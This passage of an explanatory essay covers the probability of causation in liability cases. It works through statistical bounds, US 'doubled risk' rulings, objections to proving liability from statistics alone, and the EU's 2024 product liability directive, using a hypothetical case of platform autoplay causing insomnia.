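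The bounds depend on several conditions:

- The people in the trial must be similar to the claimant in everything relevant that the analyst knows about her.
- Her use of autoplay must not itself be a sign of how likely she was to develop insomnia. People who already sleep badly may watch more videos at night, for instance.
- The trial must be large enough for sampling error to be negligible.

Dawid and colleagues call the first two conditions highly restrictive and warn that they will often be inappropriate.

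### More data, and an assumption nobody can test

Lawyers and experts often also assume that the exposure never prevents the harm, which statisticians call monotonicity. In the trial, this means that autoplay doesn't prevent insomnia in anyone, so x is exactly 0.18 and the probability of causation is exactly 0.6. Monotonicity always reduces the range to its lower end. If the harm rates are 30% with the exposure and 20% without it, the probability of causation under this assumption is 0.33 and the claim fails.

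The assumption therefore favours the company, but it contradicts a defence the company may want to use. Suppose the rates of insomnia are 30% with autoplay and 20% without, and the company argues that autoplay helps some anxious users fall asleep. If autoplay prevents insomnia in more than 5% of users, it must cause insomnia in more than 15%, since the rates differ by 10 points. That is more than half of the 30% who develop insomnia with autoplay, so causation becomes more likely than not. The trial can disprove monotonicity if it shows that autoplay lowers the rate of insomnia, but it cannot confirm the assumption. Dawid and colleagues think the assumption may be too strong and prefer to narrow the range with more data.

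Knowing more about the claimant can help. The next table adapts one of their examples to a trial in which half the users are under 18.

| Information used | Insomnia with autoplay | Insomnia without autoplay | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's age | 36% | 18% | 0.50 to 1 |
| Ages in the trial, but not the claimant's | 36% | 18% | 0.67 to 1 |
| Claimant is under 18 | 60% | 12% | 0.80 to 1 |
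| Claimant is an adult | 12% | 24% | 0 to 1 |

The overall rates put the claim exactly at the threshold for meeting the burden of proof, but the same trial's results by age strongly support a teenager's claim and provide almost no information about an adult's. Recording ages improves the bound even if the court never learns the claimant's age.

Data on how an exposure produces its effect can lower the upper bound. If autoplay causes insomnia only by delaying users' bedtimes, data on bedtimes might narrow the range from 0.6–1 to 0.6–0.76, as in another of the paper's examples. Such data never raises the lower bound, so it cannot help a claimant who needs to raise that bound to one half.

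Combining a trial with records of what users choose for themselves can narrow the range further. Suppose the trial shows that 12% of users would develop insomnia if nobody had autoplay. Suppose also that, outside the trial, 12% of all users leave autoplay off and develop insomnia. They account for everyone who would develop insomnia without autoplay, so nobody who turned it on would have developed insomnia with it off. The probability of causation is therefore 1 for every user with autoplay and insomnia. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl developed this method, which also works when users' choices are related to their health. A platform that runs experiments on its users may have both kinds of data, but a claimant will rarely have either.

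A range estimated from real data also has sampling error. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2016) discusses benfluorex, a diabetes drug that French authorities withdrew after studies linked it to heart-valve disease. One study of more than a million diabetic patients estimated a relative risk of 3.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 4.0. If the other conditions held, the lower bound on the probability of causation would be about 0.68, or 0.58 using the lower end of the confidence interval. Both exceed one half, but the study adjusted only crudely for other differences between patients, and those differences could matter more than the sampling error.

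### Courts that ask whether the risk doubled

Some US courts already use a relative risk of 2 as a guide. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (Sridharan, 2025) discusses one example, *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997). In that case, the Texas Supreme Court considered a hypothetical disease that affects 6 in 1,000 people who do not take a drug. The court reasoned that if more than 12 in 1,000 people who take the drug get the disease, the drug may be the more likely cause of a given case. It accepted that linking such statistics to the burden of proof might be too simple, but found a rational basis for doing so.

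This amounts to requiring a lower bound above one half. The court also said that if 9 in 1,000 people who take the drug get the disease, other causes are more likely to be responsible. That does not follow without monotonicity, because the probability that the drug caused the disease could then be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. The claimant would lose either way, since she has the burden of proof. Monotonicity would matter if the drug company had the burden, because without it the same figures would not prove that other causes were more likely.

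A relative risk above 2 is not always enough for the claimant. She also has to show that the product caused her own illness, usually through a doctor who rules out other plausible causes. Someone who blames asbestos for their lung cancer will find this harder if they also smoked heavily.

Dawid and colleagues end their 2017 paper by expressing sympathy for a judge whose best evidence puts the probability of causation between 0.4 and 0.8. If the claimant must prove causation and offers nothing else, the claim fails under the burden of proof, though that answer may not be satisfying.

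### Liability on statistics alone

Many philosophers and legal scholars think that even a range wholly above one half may not justify liability. Their usual example is a pedestrian injured by a negligently driven bus. Nobody saw which company the bus belonged to, but the Blue Bus Company runs 65% of the buses on the route. The bus was more likely than not one of Blue's, yet most people think it would be wrong to hold the company liable on that evidence alone.

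Scholars have offered several explanations, which Sridharan sets out:

- Judith Thomson argued that evidence needs a suitable causal connection to the fact it supports. The accident did not cause Blue's market share, whereas a witness who says the bus was blue was presumably influenced by the bus.
- David Enoch and colleagues argue that a verdict should be sensitive to the truth. If another company's bus had hit the pedestrian, the court would still have blamed Blue.
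- Martin Smith argues that good evidence would make an error surprising. If a witness is wrong, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or a lie. If the bus belonged to the smaller company, nothing needs explaining.

Another objection is that accepting 65% as enough would be unfair to Blue, which would have to pay for every unexplained accident on the route, including those its competitor caused.

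Ross replies that a rule against such evidence also causes injustice, because it guarantees that some injured people get nothing. He points to workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had negligently exposed them to it. Doctors could not show whose asbestos was responsible. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002) and later cases, British courts held that a worker could recover damages from any employer that had materially increased the risk. A California court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, where women had developed cancer because their mothers took a drug during pregnancy decades earlier. The court allowed liability in proportion to each manufacturer's market share.

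Ross argues that dividing liability by market share can also reduce the total error in a single case. Suppose the pedestrian's damages are $100,000, and Blue pays $65,000 and its only competitor $35,000. The competitor has wrongly paid $35,000 if Blue's bus was responsible, and Blue has wrongly paid $65,000 if the competitor's was. Either error is smaller than the $100,000 that the pedestrian would go without if the court dismissed the case. This calculation treats a dollar wrongly paid as no worse than a dollar of damages that the victim never receives, which Ross thinks is roughly what the civil standard of proof implies.

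Ross's argument is most persuasive when every defendant was negligent, as in the asbestos and drug cases. In the bus case, one of the two companies may have done nothing wrong. Ross answers that if both companies run similar risks, liability by market share reflects the danger each creates, and either can avoid liability by showing that its safety standards are higher. He adds that a company may reasonably bear some of the cost if it could easily have prevented the uncertainty, for instance by fitting its buses with trackers. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that could have logged its system's decisions but chose not to.

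Sridharan observes that courts regularly accept statistical evidence of causation in cases about toxic substances. Even a doctor who rules out other causes shows only that the substance is the most likely one left, which is inadequate evidence under all three explanations. His tentative solution is to distinguish the cases legally, because experts in toxic-substance cases testify directly about the likelihood of causation, while a jury in the bus case would have to infer it from market shares.

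These objections apply fully to the probability of causation but only weakly to the range for the ranking platform's weight. That range comes from the platform's own choices. If the platform had valued user benefit more, it might have shown different items, which would have moved the range. The probability of causation comes from other people's reactions to autoplay, and the trial's results would be the same whether or not autoplay harmed this claimant. The objections would apply more strongly to the platform's range if the auditor took the limit on slack from tests of other companies' systems.

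### Disclosure and presumptions in EU law

When facts are hard to prove, EU law changes who has to produce evidence and who loses without it. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it counts software as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so the claimant doesn't have to show what the product's objective was. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release.

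The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Three provisions can make this easier.

- **Disclosure.** Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court limits this to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
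- **Typical damage.** If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it is to presume is likely.

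A court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumptions can reverse the result when a range crosses the threshold. Suppose a court has found a feed's autoplay defective, and the rates of insomnia are 30% with it and 20% without. The probability of causation is between 0.33 and 1, so a user who had to prove causation from these figures would lose. If insomnia is typical of the defect, however, the court presumes causation and the company has to disprove it. The company cannot do so with the same range, so the user wins. The company could succeed if it persuaded the court that autoplay never prevents insomnia, since the probability would then be 0.33. The directive does not say how strong a rebuttal must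 be, so this example assumes that the national court requires the company to show that causation is less likely than not.

The rule on excessive difficulty helps claimants less, because they still have to show that the defect or causal link is likely. A range of 0.6 to 1 should be enough if "likely" means more likely than not, but the directive's definitions do not cover the word. A range of 0.33 to 1 might not be enough, because it includes values below 0.5. It could still make the claim plausible enough to obtain disclosure of the company's own experiments, which might then narrow the range.

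The EU's Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in two rulings described in Mondaq's *Defective by design*. In 2015, it held that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with a significantly higher failure rate than normal, without proof that the particular device was faulty. In 2017, it allowed national courts to rely on serious, specific and consistent presumptions about whether a vaccine had caused an illness, even without a scientific consensus. In the pacemaker case, the court accepted a statistic about a group as proof of a defect in one device, which would seem to be unacceptable under the objections to statistical evidence.

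Many harms from algorithms fall outside the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. A customer who paid too much because of a pricing algorithm, or an applicant wrongly rejected because of a credit score, would have to claim under a different law unless they also suffered one of these kinds of damage.

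Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. In Germany, the Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German rules will apply to apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. In Austria, the consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and the government had not put a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

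The EU also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents involving AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to revive the directive.
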